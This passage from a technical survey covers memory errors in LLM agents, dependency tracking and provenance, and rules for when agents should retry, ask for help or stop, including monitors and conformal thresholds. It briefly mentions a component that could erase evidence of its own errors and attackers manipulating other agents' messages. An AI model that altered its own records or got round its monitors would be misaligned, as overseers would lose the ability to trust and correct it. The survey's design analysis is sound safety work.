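*MemGuard* (2026) distinguishes errors in writing a memory from errors in retrieving it or combining it with others, and notes that writing errors often lead to errors in the later steps. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) measured the writing step directly by testing memory systems, which pick facts out of conversations, store and update them, and supply them to a model when they seem relevant. The conversations involved 20 simulated users, with about 160,000 tokens and 750 facts to remember per user. The simulated assistant sometimes made false remarks that the user never confirmed and that a memory system should not store.

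| System | Share of facts stored | Accuracy of stored entries | False remarks ignored | Updates made correctly | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 25.5% | 53.0% |
| Mem0-Graph | 43.3% | 61.9% | 55.7% | 24.5% | 54.7% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 80.8% | 5.2% | 35.3% |
| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 44.9% | 62.1% | 67.2% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 51.8% | 16.4% | 54.1% |
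| Zep | (not measurable) | (not measurable) | (not measurable) | 47.3% | 55.5% |

MemOS stored the most facts and answered the most questions correctly, but it also stored more than half of the false remarks. Memobase ignored most of the false remarks, largely because it stored so little. Nearly all the failed updates were omissions, which Chen and colleagues attribute mainly to the first step, since a system can't update a fact it never stored.

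A second version extended each user's history to a million tokens by adding irrelevant conversation. Mem0 then stored only 3.2% of the facts, and MemOS ignored only 28.9% of the false remarks. GPT-4o scored the results, so the exact percentages depend on its judgement.

A filter that keeps only useful memories won't remove the false ones. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) gives the example of an entry that dates someone's graduation to 2015 when the conversation gave 2012. The wrong year is just as relevant, new and recent as the right one. The paper therefore proposes checking whether the source supports an entry before saving it. Labeling each entry as the user's statement or the assistant's would probably help too, because the false remarks in HaluMem all came from the assistant.

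### How agents copy their own mistakes

Some agents store whole attempts at tasks and use the most similar ones as examples for a new task. Xiong, Lin and colleagues studied three such agents in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), all running mainly on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about health records, one predicted a car's path, and one identified attacks in network traffic. When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agents tended to produce a very similar output, whether or not the stored output was right.

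Each agent started with 100 or 180 examples. The researchers compared four policies for adding new ones and measured the share of tasks each agent completed correctly.

| What the agent added to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that an LLM approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
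| Attempts that matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The agents did worse when they saved every attempt than when they saved nothing, clearly so for two of them. To test whether copied errors were responsible, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving task with the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's stored outputs with correct ones. Performance improved immediately. The gap between the two versions then widened over the run when the agent saved every attempt or used the LLM's approval to decide what to save. Because only the stored outputs differed, this is good evidence that the agent was copying errors from memory.

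The last row of the table is the most favourable and the least realistic. Xiong and colleagues call it human evaluation, but they simulated the human by comparing each attempt with the known answer. A deployed system would need a substitute for the known answer, such as a test that the code has to pass or a correction from the user.

An agent can also fill its memory with errors without any outside interference. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), the agent itself wrote every false record added after the starting point, in good faith, based on what it had read, and its memory became 99% false. A defence that looks for entries planted by an attacker would have found nothing to flag.

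### Which memories to delete

Xiong and colleagues also tested three rules for deleting examples. The first removes examples that the agent has rarely retrieved recently, the second removes those that have led to poor results after several uses, and the third combines the two. The table gives the success rate and the final number of stored examples when the agent saved only attempts that matched the correct answer.

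| Deletion rule | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |
| Rarely retrieved | 39.0% (302) | 50.9% (467) | 61.8% (148) |
| Poor results | 42.7% (784) | 51.8% (846) | 67.7% (755) |
| Combined | 42.9% (248) | 49.8% (323) | 63.5% (82) |

Deleting rarely used examples saved a lot of space with little loss in performance. Deleting examples with poor results improved all three agents, although the gain in driving was small. These examples had often looked similar to the new task without leading the agent to a similar output, so they gave it little guidance.

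These gains depended on correctly identifying poor results. When an LLM did the judging, deletion by results lowered the success rate on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1% and on driving from 37.0% to 34.0%. A weak judge admits bad examples and later deletes good ones, so a team without a reliable judge is better off deleting by use.

Agents often also store general rules, such as "always check the cabinet first". Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how a bad rule can return after it is deleted. The agent saves several runs that the rule influenced, and later derives the same rule from them. The paper's remedy is to save only the runs and their outcomes. The agent writes new guidance for each task when that seems useful, and discards it afterwards.

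Across three benchmarks and three models, this design succeeded on an average of 59.9% of new tasks, compared with 53.5% for an agent that saved only runs and 49.3% for one that saved both runs and rules. The design also chose how to use its past runs, so its advantage may not come only from discarding guidance. The closest test of discarding compared agents that wrote guidance in the same way but either kept or dropped it. Dropping it raised Llama-4-Scout's success on ALFWorld from 26.7% to 54.7%, and Qwen3-Coder-Next's from 92.7% to 96.0%. Both models also improved on WebShop.

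The evidence that bad rules regenerate is weaker, because the researchers found only associations between earlier and later rules, which don't prove that the earlier rules caused the later ones. Discarding the rules also doesn't undo the runs they influenced. A log of the rules in the agent's input during each run would at least show which runs to recheck.

### Memories that were true when the agent wrote them

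An entry that was correct when written can also become wrong later. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) give the example in *STALE* of a user who mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The second statement makes a cycling route a bad suggestion, though it doesn't contradict the first. Their benchmark has 400 such cases, each with three questions.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 55.2% of the questions correctly, and GPT-5.4 handled 15.7%. Both models now have successors. The wording of the question made a large difference. When a new statement concerned the same fact as the old one, such as where the user lived, Gemini recognised the change in 92% of cases if the question asked about it directly, but in only 30% if the question took the old fact for granted. When the model had to infer the change from something else, such as the broken leg, the figures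 were 69% and 14%.

LightMem, one of the memory systems tested, retrieved the new information for about three quarters of the direct and misleading questions, so finding it wasn't the main difficulty. But when new information arrived, the system marked only 3.3% of the outdated entries it found as needing an update. Chao and colleagues therefore built a prototype that decides which old entries still hold when it saves new information. With this addition, GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 8.7% to 68.0%, but it still handled fewer than half of the ordinary requests that mentioned neither the old fact nor the new one.

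Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, studied outdated entries whose consequences are easier to define. Their agent may publish software and other items only if they pass a check. In one case, a library passes because a model it uses passes, and the model passes because its signing key is valid. Many conversations later, the user mentions that someone has revoked the key, but doesn't mention the library. The memory "the library passed" was true when the agent saved it.

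With an ordinary memory of separate facts, the agent published 844 (62%) of the 1,364 items that failed because of something they depended on. It could have checked each item, but its instructions told it to reuse conclusions already in memory. When the retrieved entries contained nothing about the failed dependency and the agent decided without a check, it published 645 of 657 items. Even when it could see the whole memory during both writing and reading, the agent still published 25% of the failing items, so it evidently couldn't reconstruct the chain of dependencies reliably.

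### Withdrawing a claim and what rests on it

AI researchers worked on this problem long before LLMs. A truth maintenance system, which Jon Doyle described in 1979, stores each belief with its justifications, meaning the other beliefs from which the system derived it. *Problem Solving and Truth Maintenance Systems* explains that each belief also has a list of the justifications it helps to support. The system labels the beliefs it currently accepts IN and the rest OUT. When it withdraws a premise, it follows these lists forward and relabels any belief that has lost its support.

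Suppose the accounts system has five claims in memory and learns that the extractor read the wrong row for claim 1.

| No. | Claim | Justification | After withdrawing claim 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | This year's cost was $71.2 billion | Premise, from a filing | OUT |
| 2 | Last year's cost was $65.7 billion | Premise, from a filing | IN |
| 3 | Costs rose 8.4% | Claims 1 and 2 together | OUT |
| 4 | The main supply contract expires in March | Premise, from the contract | IN |
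| 5 | The company should review its suppliers | Claim 3, or claim 4 | IN |

Claim 3 depends on both cost figures, so the system withdraws it along with claim 1. Claim 5 still has one of its two justifications, so it stays. If the company then renews the contract and the system withdraws claim 4, it also withdraws claim 5.

OUT means that the system has no valid reason to believe a claim, not that the claim is false, so costs might still have risen. A system also has to trace support back to premises. Otherwise, a summary and the note it came from could justify each other, and both would stay IN after their original source was gone.

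Johan de Kleer's assumption-based version, from 1986, stores, for each claim, the sets of premises that are each enough to support it. In the example, claim 3 has the set {1, 2}, and claim 5 has the sets {1, 2} and {4}. A claim holds as long as at least one of its sets is intact. This makes it easy to keep alternatives side by side, so the system could store conclusions from both $71.2 billion and $63.1 billion and look up which of them hold under each reading. *MemShift* (2026) mentions de Kleer's version as a forerunner of today's methods for invalidating memories.

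Wang, Wu and colleagues applied the idea to LLM memory in a system called Tether. When the agent saves a successful check, it also records the exact version of each item the result depended on. Before Tether supplies the result again, a program follows these links through the whole memory. If any item it reaches has failed or has a newer version, Tether presents the result as unsettled, and the agent usually runs a new check.

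With Tether, the agent published 4 of the 1,364 items instead of 844, and it made 37% fewer checks than an agent that checked everything. Discarding all earlier successful checks whenever any item failed was just as safe but required 32% more checks than Tether. The links therefore greatly improved safety compared with an ordinary memory, but mainly saved work compared with starting over.

A system can mark outdated memory entries instead of deleting them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use four states in *PACMI*: active, needs verification, historical only and superseded. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the Sydney address is superseded and a restaurant recommendation based on it needs verification. The old address is still the right answer to a question about where the user lived before.

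PACMI gave the most accurate answers on the researchers' own benchmark of 300 questions. Turning off the step that carries a change to dependent entries raised wrong answers from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance. The benchmark supplied the links between entries, so it doesn't test whether a system can find them.

### Recording how each result came about

A system can withdraw everything that depends on a false figure only if it has a record of what used that figure. The most widely adopted standard for such records is PROV, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). It describes a process as a set of entities (pieces of data), activities (which use and produce entities) and agents (the people or software responsible), connected by named relations.

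| Relation | In the accounts example |
|---|---|
| used | The extraction used this year's filing |
| wasGeneratedBy | The extraction produced "$71.2 billion" |
| wasAssociatedWith | The extractor carried out the extraction |
| wasAttributedTo | The extractor is responsible for "$71.2 billion" |

This is too coarse to explain an LLM's mistake, because the same extractor may behave differently with another prompt or model. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) therefore also records each model call, including the prompt, the response, and the model's name and settings, and links each use of a tool to the model calls that informed it. Once a developer marks a function for recording, the software captures most of this automatically, so the agent doesn't have to write its own history.

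Souza and colleagues developed the model for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors measure each layer, a simulation predicts how the next layers would turn out under different settings, and an LLM chooses which of those settings to use. Since each choice informs the next, one bad choice can affect many layers. Someone who notices a strange choice can trace it back through the record to the prompt and sensor data, then forward to every later layer it influenced.

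In the accounts example, tracing "$71.2 billion" forwards would lead to the growth rate, the sentence about supply chains, the memory entry and the next year's report. It could also reveal an order that the system had placed because of the figure. Withdrawing the claim wouldn't cancel that order, but someone would know to check it.

Souza and colleagues demonstrated five types of query on a workflow that imitates the printer's. They didn't measure whether the records help people find errors faster or more often. For memory, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends also recording the question that triggered a search, the entries it returned, their sources and validity, and the outputs those entries influenced.

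### A formula for the origin of a claim

A PROV record can show that a claim has three inputs without showing whether it needs all of them or only some. In *Provenance Semirings*, Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007) solved this for databases by giving every result a formula. Multiplication joins the inputs that one derivation needs, and addition separates alternative derivations. For example, the formula 2*r*² + *rs*, from Gatterbauer's *Principles of scalable data management*, means that there are three ways to derive a result. Two use *r* twice, and the third uses *r* and *s* once each.

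Suppose the accounts system concludes that the cost was $63.1 billion. It has three premises:

- **A:** the retriever found the right filing (probability 0.8).
- **B:** the extractor read the cost row correctly (0.9).
- **C:** the extractor read both revenue and gross profit correctly, which gives the cost by subtraction (0.5).

The claim follows from A and B, or from A and C, so its formula is AB + AC. If the system withdraws B, it sets B to zero and AC remains. If it withdraws A, both terms become zero. The two terms correspond to de Kleer's sets, {A, B} and {A, C}.

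The same formula gives the probability that at least one derivation holds, if the three premises are independent of each other. The first derivation has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and the second 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. It is tempting to combine them as if they were independent:

1 − (1 − 0.72) × (1 − 0.40) = 0.832

But both derivations use the same filing, and if it is the wrong one, both fail. The correct calculation counts A once. The system needs A, and it also needs at least one of B and C:

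0.8 × [1 − (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.5)] = 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76

The wrong method gives the claim a probability above 0.8, which is impossible because both derivations need the filing, and the filing has only a 0.8 chance of being right. PropUQ-MAS's rule had the same shared-source problem. Recording the formula avoids it because A appears by name in both terms. But the probabilities can't just replace the letters in AB + AC, since 0.72 + 0.40 is more than 1. A program has to work out which combinations of premises make the claim hold. With 20 premises, there are about a million combinations, so large formulas need shortcuts or sampling.

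Green and colleagues show that calculations for probabilistic databases, for databases with missing information and for counting duplicate results are special cases of one method. Unlike a database query, which follows its rules exactly, an LLM can draw a wrong conclusion from correct premises. We can account for this by adding a factor to the formula for each step of reasoning. If each of the two derivations above also had an independent 10% chance of faulty reasoning, the probability would fall from 0.76 to about 0.72.

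### Missing links and links that reach too far

All these methods depend on knowing what each result relied on, and a language model's own account of this is unreliable. The model may cite a filing for a figure it remembered from training, as the research on unfaithful citations showed. Tether took its links from statements in conversations, and it recorded almost all of them when the user described an item's dependencies in the same session as the check. When the user described them two sessions later, Tether recorded only 66% of the links, and the agent published 22.1% of the items that had a failed dependency.

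The outcome depended on whether the chain of links was complete. Across all the timings in that test, the agent published 1 of 370 failing items when the chain was complete and 40 of 81 when a link was missing. Wang, Wu and colleagues conclude that an agent that must never publish a bad item should still check everything if its links may be incomplete.

Software can instead record everything in the model's input when it produced a claim. This doesn't rely on the model to report what it used, but *MemShift* points out that the record only approximates the claim's true dependencies. It omits information learned in training and includes inputs that didn't affect the claim. Suppose a claim lists 20 memories as inputs, and each has an independent 2% chance of later being withdrawn. A system that withdraws a claim whenever any listed input is withdrawn would withdraw this one 33% of the time, even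 if only one of the 20 memories mattered.

Tether also withdrew too many results. It required a recheck whenever a dependency had a newer version, which affected 9.6% of the stored results that were still valid. The agent had to repeat the recheck each time it needed such a result, because a successful recheck didn't remove the newer version from memory. An unnecessary check usually does little harm, but withdrawing too many results can leave a system with few to reuse.

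Rebuilding withdrawn results is also harder with LLMs than with databases. A database can recompute a table and get the same result from the same data, but an LLM that rewrites a summary from corrected sources may introduce a new error, so the new summary needs to be checked.

Software outside a component should keep the records about it, because a component that can edit its own records could overwrite or delete the evidence of its errors.

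The storage required depends on how much detail a system keeps. Tether's links took up 11% of its memory, and writing them increased the text the model processed and produced for memory by 21%. Gatterbauer puts the overhead of provenance records at about 30% for ORCHESTRA, a system for sharing data between databases. Saving every prompt and response, as PROV-AGENT does, can take far more space than saving a list of links.

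Full prompts also contain whatever users and documents disclosed, including personal data. If a user asks the system to forget a medical condition, deleting the memory entry leaves copies in the prompts, and summaries and recommendations based on the entry. The system needs dependency records to find these, but those records may also reveal the condition. Keeping only reference numbers in the log, and the content in a separate store with tighter access, would reduce the exposure and still let a program find what it has to delete.

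## When should a system check, ask for help or stop?

A warning improves a result only if it leads to a useful action. Six actions are common, and each suits a different cause of doubt.

| Action | When it can help | In the accounts example |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | The failure was random | Repeat a download that timed out |
| Retrieve more | Evidence is missing | Search for this year's filing |
| Use a stronger model | The evidence is there but hard to interpret | Have a larger model choose between the three rows |
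| Ask the user | The request is ambiguous | Ask which year the user means |
| Hand over to a person | The decision needs judgement or authority | Have an accountant approve the supplier order |
| Stop | No other action is worth its cost | Report that the filing is unavailable |

The monitor for coding agents in *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) can let an action proceed, withhold it and send the agent feedback, or suspend the run and ask a person a specific question. It lets the action proceed unless there is enough evidence that intervening would help complete the task.

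### Comparing the system with whoever would help

The oldest rule for this decision, which Chow published in 1970, sets a threshold on risk. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and λ for declining to answer, the system should answer only when its best answer has at least a 1 − λ probability of being correct. With λ = 0.05, the threshold is 95%. The threshold depends only on the penalties, but the rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated.

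Chow's rule gives declining a fixed cost, whereas a person who takes over a case can also get it wrong. Learning to defer, a later approach that Lin and colleagues describe, therefore hands a case over when:

system's expected loss > expert's expected loss + cost of asking

Suppose a correct figure earns 100 points and asking a person deducts 5. On a blurred scan, the extractor has a 20% risk of error and a person has 18%, so asking adds an expected 2 points, which is less than the deduction. On an unusual but readable table, the extractor's risk is 10% and the person's is 1%, so asking adds an expected 9 points. The system should ask about the table, even though the extractor is more likely to be wrong about the scan.

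The same reasoning applies to choosing a question for the user. Lin and colleagues describe a method that picks the question expected to most reduce uncertainty about the user's intent, and asks it only if that reduction justifies interrupting the user. If the user is equally likely to mean either of two years, asking which one removes one bit of uncertainty. The extractor's near-tie between three rows has more entropy, at 1.58 bits, but a user who has never seen the filing can't resolve it.

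### Two runs with the same risk

In a long run, the risk of failure is a poor trigger because it doesn't show whether help would still make a difference. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, propose using the intervention advantage instead:

intervention advantage = expected value after intervening − expected value of continuing

Suppose success earns 100 points, failure earns none and asking for help deducts 5. Two runs each have a 40% risk of failure. In run A, it is unclear which row the extractor should use, and an accountant could identify the right one. In run B, the system has already sent the wrong order, and the supplier will probably refuse to cancel it.

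| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of failure if the system continues | 40% | 40% |
| Risk of failure if it asks | 10% | 38% |
| Value of continuing | 60 | 60 |
| Value of asking, after its cost | 90 − 5 = 85 | 62 − 5 = 57 |
| Intervention advantage | +25 | −3 |

Any threshold on risk gives the same decision for both runs, so it must be wrong for one of them. Recalibrating the risk score doesn't help, because both runs would still have the same score. Risk alone would be enough if asking always led to success and always carried the same penalty, which is close to what Chow's rule assumes.

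To measure how much this matters, Zhang and colleagues replayed agents on ALFWorld's simulated household tasks up to a chosen point, then tried letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert program, and quitting. They also trained two otherwise identical monitors, one to predict failure and one to predict the value of handing over. The average value lost compared with the best option was 0.51 for the first monitor and 0.09 for the second.

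The failure score worked badly because it grouped together situations that called for different actions. Among points scoring above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. In a separate test, recalibration cut the calibration error of the agent's confidence from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve the decisions based on that confidence.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a live test on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the helper and two much smaller models as the agents. A monitor trained on the outcomes of handovers sent 35% of the tasks to GPT-5.4, and 45% of all tasks succeeded. A monitor triggered by predicted failure sent 48%, and 37% of all tasks succeeded. When GPT-5.4 received every task, 40% succeeded.

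The better monitor was still only slightly useful by the study's measure, which scores a success as 1, a failure as −1 and quitting as 0, minus small penalties. Its average score was 0.03 higher than quitting every task at the start. Some of its advantage may come from quitting at better times. On two reasoning benchmarks, where the only help was the same model checking its own answer, the gains were small, and one could be zero.

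Training such a monitor also requires an environment that can return to an earlier state. Trying the extra options roughly doubled the resources needed to collect data, although in another test a quarter of the extra trials gave 92% of the benefit.

### What a false alarm costs

An unnecessary intervention can ruin a run that would have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, express the overall effect as:

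change in success rate = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*

Intervention helps only if *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*), where *p* is the failure rate without intervention, *r* is the share of failures that intervention turns into successes, and *d* is the share of successes that it turns into failures.

A small model trained to predict failure did so with an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out tasks. When it raised an alarm, the system either undid the agent's last action or showed the agent a warning. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the best of these settings left GLM-4.7's success rate unchanged at 70%, while MiniMax-M2.1's fell from 64% to at most 38.5%. The same alarms can therefore greatly reduce one agent's success rate without reducing another's.

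Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot on 50 tasks before deployment. Their ALFWorld pilot with Qwen-3-8B gave *p* ≈ 0.89, *r* ≈ 0.12 and *d* ≈ 0.56. At these values, intervention should help when more than 82% of tasks fail, and the formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. In the full test, the largest statistically significant gain was 2.8 points.

Within a pilot, the rule is just another way to check whether the success rate rose. It is more useful when a team expects a different failure rate in deployment, but only if *r* and *d* stay the same. Both rates partly reflect chance, since even without an alarm an agent can fail a task it solved earlier. The estimate of *d* is also rough, because only about five of the 50 tasks succeeded without intervention.

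### Letting low confidence trigger reflection

In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, the agent states its confidence at every step, along with the reason for any doubt. Both stay in its memory so that it can take them into account later. If its confidence falls below a threshold, typically 0.8 or higher, the agent reconsiders before it acts. It generates three alternatives in response to the stated reason, then scores each proposed action by adding the confidences of the alternatives that propose it and dividing by three.

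Suppose two of the three alternatives are to reread the table, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, and the third is to keep the figure of $71.2 billion, with a confidence of 0.95. Rereading scores 0.57 and keeping the figure scores 0.32, so the agent rereads the table. If the best score is still below the threshold and the agent has seen only its most recent steps, it loads the full history and tries again.

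| Version | Success on ALFWorld | Success on WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Confidence and reasons in memory | 65.7% | 31.4% |
| Repeated sampling without the confidence trigger | 69.5% | 37.1% |
| Reflection at low confidence | 72.9% | 38.6% |
| Memory and reflection | 74.3% | 42.9% |

Reflection contributed much more than memory did. Repeated sampling alone produced over half of the full method's gain, so the stated doubts account for only part of that gain.

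The paper reports that the method fixed 14.3% of the ordinary agent's failures and broke 3.6% of its successes. These figures match the 10.7-point gain on ALFWorld only if they are percentages of all tasks. In that case, the method fixed about 39% of failures and broke about 6% of successes (*r* ≈ 0.39 and *d* ≈ 0.06 in Vasudev and colleagues' terms), so this kind of reflection would help whenever more than about 13% of tasks fail.

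Reflection also often raised the agent's confidence more in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded, a pattern the paper calls "delusional confirmation". A rise in confidence after reflection is therefore weak evidence that the agent has solved the problem.

### Where to place a limited number of checks

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same reflection method on difficult web research questions. It compared reflection with letting the agent finish and, if its final confidence was below 90%, telling it that its answer was probably wrong and restarting it. Restarting was more accurate than reflection with both models on all three benchmarks, for a similar number of steps.

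Low confidence halfway through a run predicts failure poorly, probably because it often concerns a line of search that the agent is about to abandon. In 87% of runs on BrowseComp, a set of hard web searches, the agent changed direction at least once. Across the three benchmarks, flagging runs with confidence below 90% at the halfway point caught nearly every run that later failed, but only 64% of the flagged runs failed, compared with 62% of all runs. When the same threshold was applied at the end, 88% of the flagged runs had failed.

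Waiting until the end to check works for web searches because they leave nothing to undo. Commands in a coding task can change files, and Li and colleagues found that confidence halfway through these tasks was more informative. An agent that orders from suppliers can't wait until the end. Lin and colleagues describe a safeguard in which the system withholds whole classes of irreversible actions in advance, regardless of the agent's confidence at each step.

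*When to Ask for Help* (2022) trained agents to request a reset when they estimated that their current state was probably irreversible. With this method, a person doesn't have to watch the training constantly, but the agent asks for help too late to prevent actions that a reset can't undo, such as a payment.

When reviewers' time is limited, they should spend it on the checks that are most useful per minute. Suppose a reviewer has an hour. Comparing an extracted figure with its source row takes two minutes, and tracing every claim in a finished report takes 15, so the reviewer can check 30 figures or four reports. If 20% of the figures are wrong and half of the reports contain an error, the reviewer would find about six errors by checking figures, or errors in about two of the reports.

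Early checks take little work because the figure is still next to its source, but they can't detect a false explanation that the writer adds later. Checking figures early and reviewing only the reports that lead to high-stakes actions would cover both wrong figures and false explanations, though Singh and Pawar's experiment with gates doesn't establish how much of the gates' benefit came from checking early.

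A system can also ask for help only at the difficult moments of a run. *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (2025) found that this could work better than having the helper take over difficult tasks entirely, for a similar amount of help. But asking whenever the estimated chance of success falls below a simple threshold can waste help. The helper may make one move that raises the estimate, so the weaker agent takes over again and soon gets stuck.

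### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

Most confidence thresholds are only as reliable as the confidence scores. Conformal prediction uses examples with known answers to set a threshold that guarantees a chosen error rate, even if the scores are badly calibrated. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) credits Vovk and collaborators with developing it over decades. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) stresses that it needs no assumptions about the model and few about the data.

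Suppose the accounts team wants the options it keeps to include the correct row at least 90% of the time, and it has 99 filings that the model hasn't seen, with the correct row known for each.

1. For each filing, compute a score of 1 minus the confidence that the extractor gave to the correct row.
2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest, because 90% of 99 + 1 is 90. Suppose it is 0.68.
3. For a new filing, keep every row with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.68 = 0.32.
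4. Proceed if one row is left, and ask for help otherwise.

In the near-tie, the confidences are 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, so two rows remain and the system asks. With confidences of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, only one row remains and the system proceeds.

The guarantee holds because the new filing's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest. This assumes the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely.

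The 90% is an average over cases. If 80% of filings are clean and 20% are poor scans, the system could keep the correct row for every clean filing but only half of the scans. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction* notes that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual case without further assumptions.

### Robots that ask, and systems with several stages

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system that decides when a robot should ask a person what to do. An LLM proposes several next steps, and conformal prediction removes the unlikely ones. If more than one is left, the robot asks for help. For example, if someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one, the robot should ask which they mean.

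In a task with several steps, each action affects what the robot sees next, so the steps are not exchangeable. Ren and colleagues therefore treated each whole task as one example and scored it by the step where the model had the least confidence in the correct option. They then applied the threshold calculated from these scores to every step.

In a food-sorting task with a 75% target, the robot planned correctly in 76% of trials and completed the task in 74%, compared with 38% without help. But it asked for help in 92% of trials. In a kitchen test with an 85% target, 87% of plans were correct but only 76% of tasks succeeded, because the guarantee doesn't cover whether the robot can carry out the plan. A weaker language model can meet the same target by asking for help more often.

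Guarantees for separate stages weaken when combined, just as accuracies do. If each of three stages has 90% coverage, all three may be covered only 70% of the time. If each of 20 steps has a 5% error rate, the upper bound on the chance of at least one error is 100%, which guarantees nothing.

*PASC* (Kotte, 2026) solves this in much the same way as Ren and colleagues, by calibrating on the worst score from any stage. On a pipeline that finds, identifies and classifies names in news texts, the reported coverage was 96.4% against a 90% target, compared with 86.5% when each stage had its own threshold. With an 80% target, coverage was only 76.6%.

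Kotte's scores are based on the model's confidence in its top choice, whether or not that choice is correct. The 96.4% is therefore the share of texts on which every stage was confident enough, and it doesn't show how often the output was right.

### When each step changes the next one's inputs

Calibrating on whole tasks accounts for the effects of the robot's own actions, but the guarantee still assumes that new tasks resemble those used for calibration. A deployed system can easily break this assumption. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several reasons: users adapt to earlier answers, retrieval sources change, tools create feedback loops and developers update models.

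Other agents can break the assumption even if the questions stay the same. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) considers a model that is calibrated while answering alone but sees other agents' answers once deployed. Those answers change its confidence on the same questions, so the guarantee from the old threshold no longer holds. An attacker who controls the other agents' messages can cause this deliberately.

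*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new prompts. This improved coverage on unfamiliar subjects, but the method needs enough new prompts to estimate how they differ from the calibration examples, and it wouldn't detect a change in how the model responds to the same prompt.

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* points to online versions of conformal prediction, which adjust the threshold as outcomes arrive, and to tests that stay valid however often someone checks the results. Adjusting the threshold requires finding out soon after each answer whether it was right. For the accounts system, the safest simple step is to calibrate on complete runs of the deployed system and recalibrate after every change of model or data source.

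### The person who receives the warning

Handing over to a person helps only if the person decides well. Ren and colleagues assume, in both their guarantee and their experiments, that people always answer the robot's questions faithfully. In the kitchen test, the robot asked for help in 67% of trials. If people had chosen wrongly one time in ten, the share of correct plans could have fallen by up to about 7 percentage points. In Zhang and colleagues' live test, the system handed over to another model rather than a person, so neither study shows how people respond to warnings.

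Xia and colleagues point out that ranking cases well may be enough for a score used to decide which to inspect first, but a warning to a person also has to be accurate and easy to interpret. For example, an accountant who reads "Cost figure unconfirmed: two rows match" knows where to look. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* also warns that people may treat high stated confidence as a guarantee of correctness.

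Learning to defer can account for these weaknesses because it already compares the system's expected loss with the expert's. The team has to measure the expert's loss on the cases that the system hands over, under normal time pressure. It could mix cases with known errors into the reviewers' ordinary work and count how many they catch. If reviewers who receive 50 warnings a day catch only half the errors, sending them more warnings could make the system worse.
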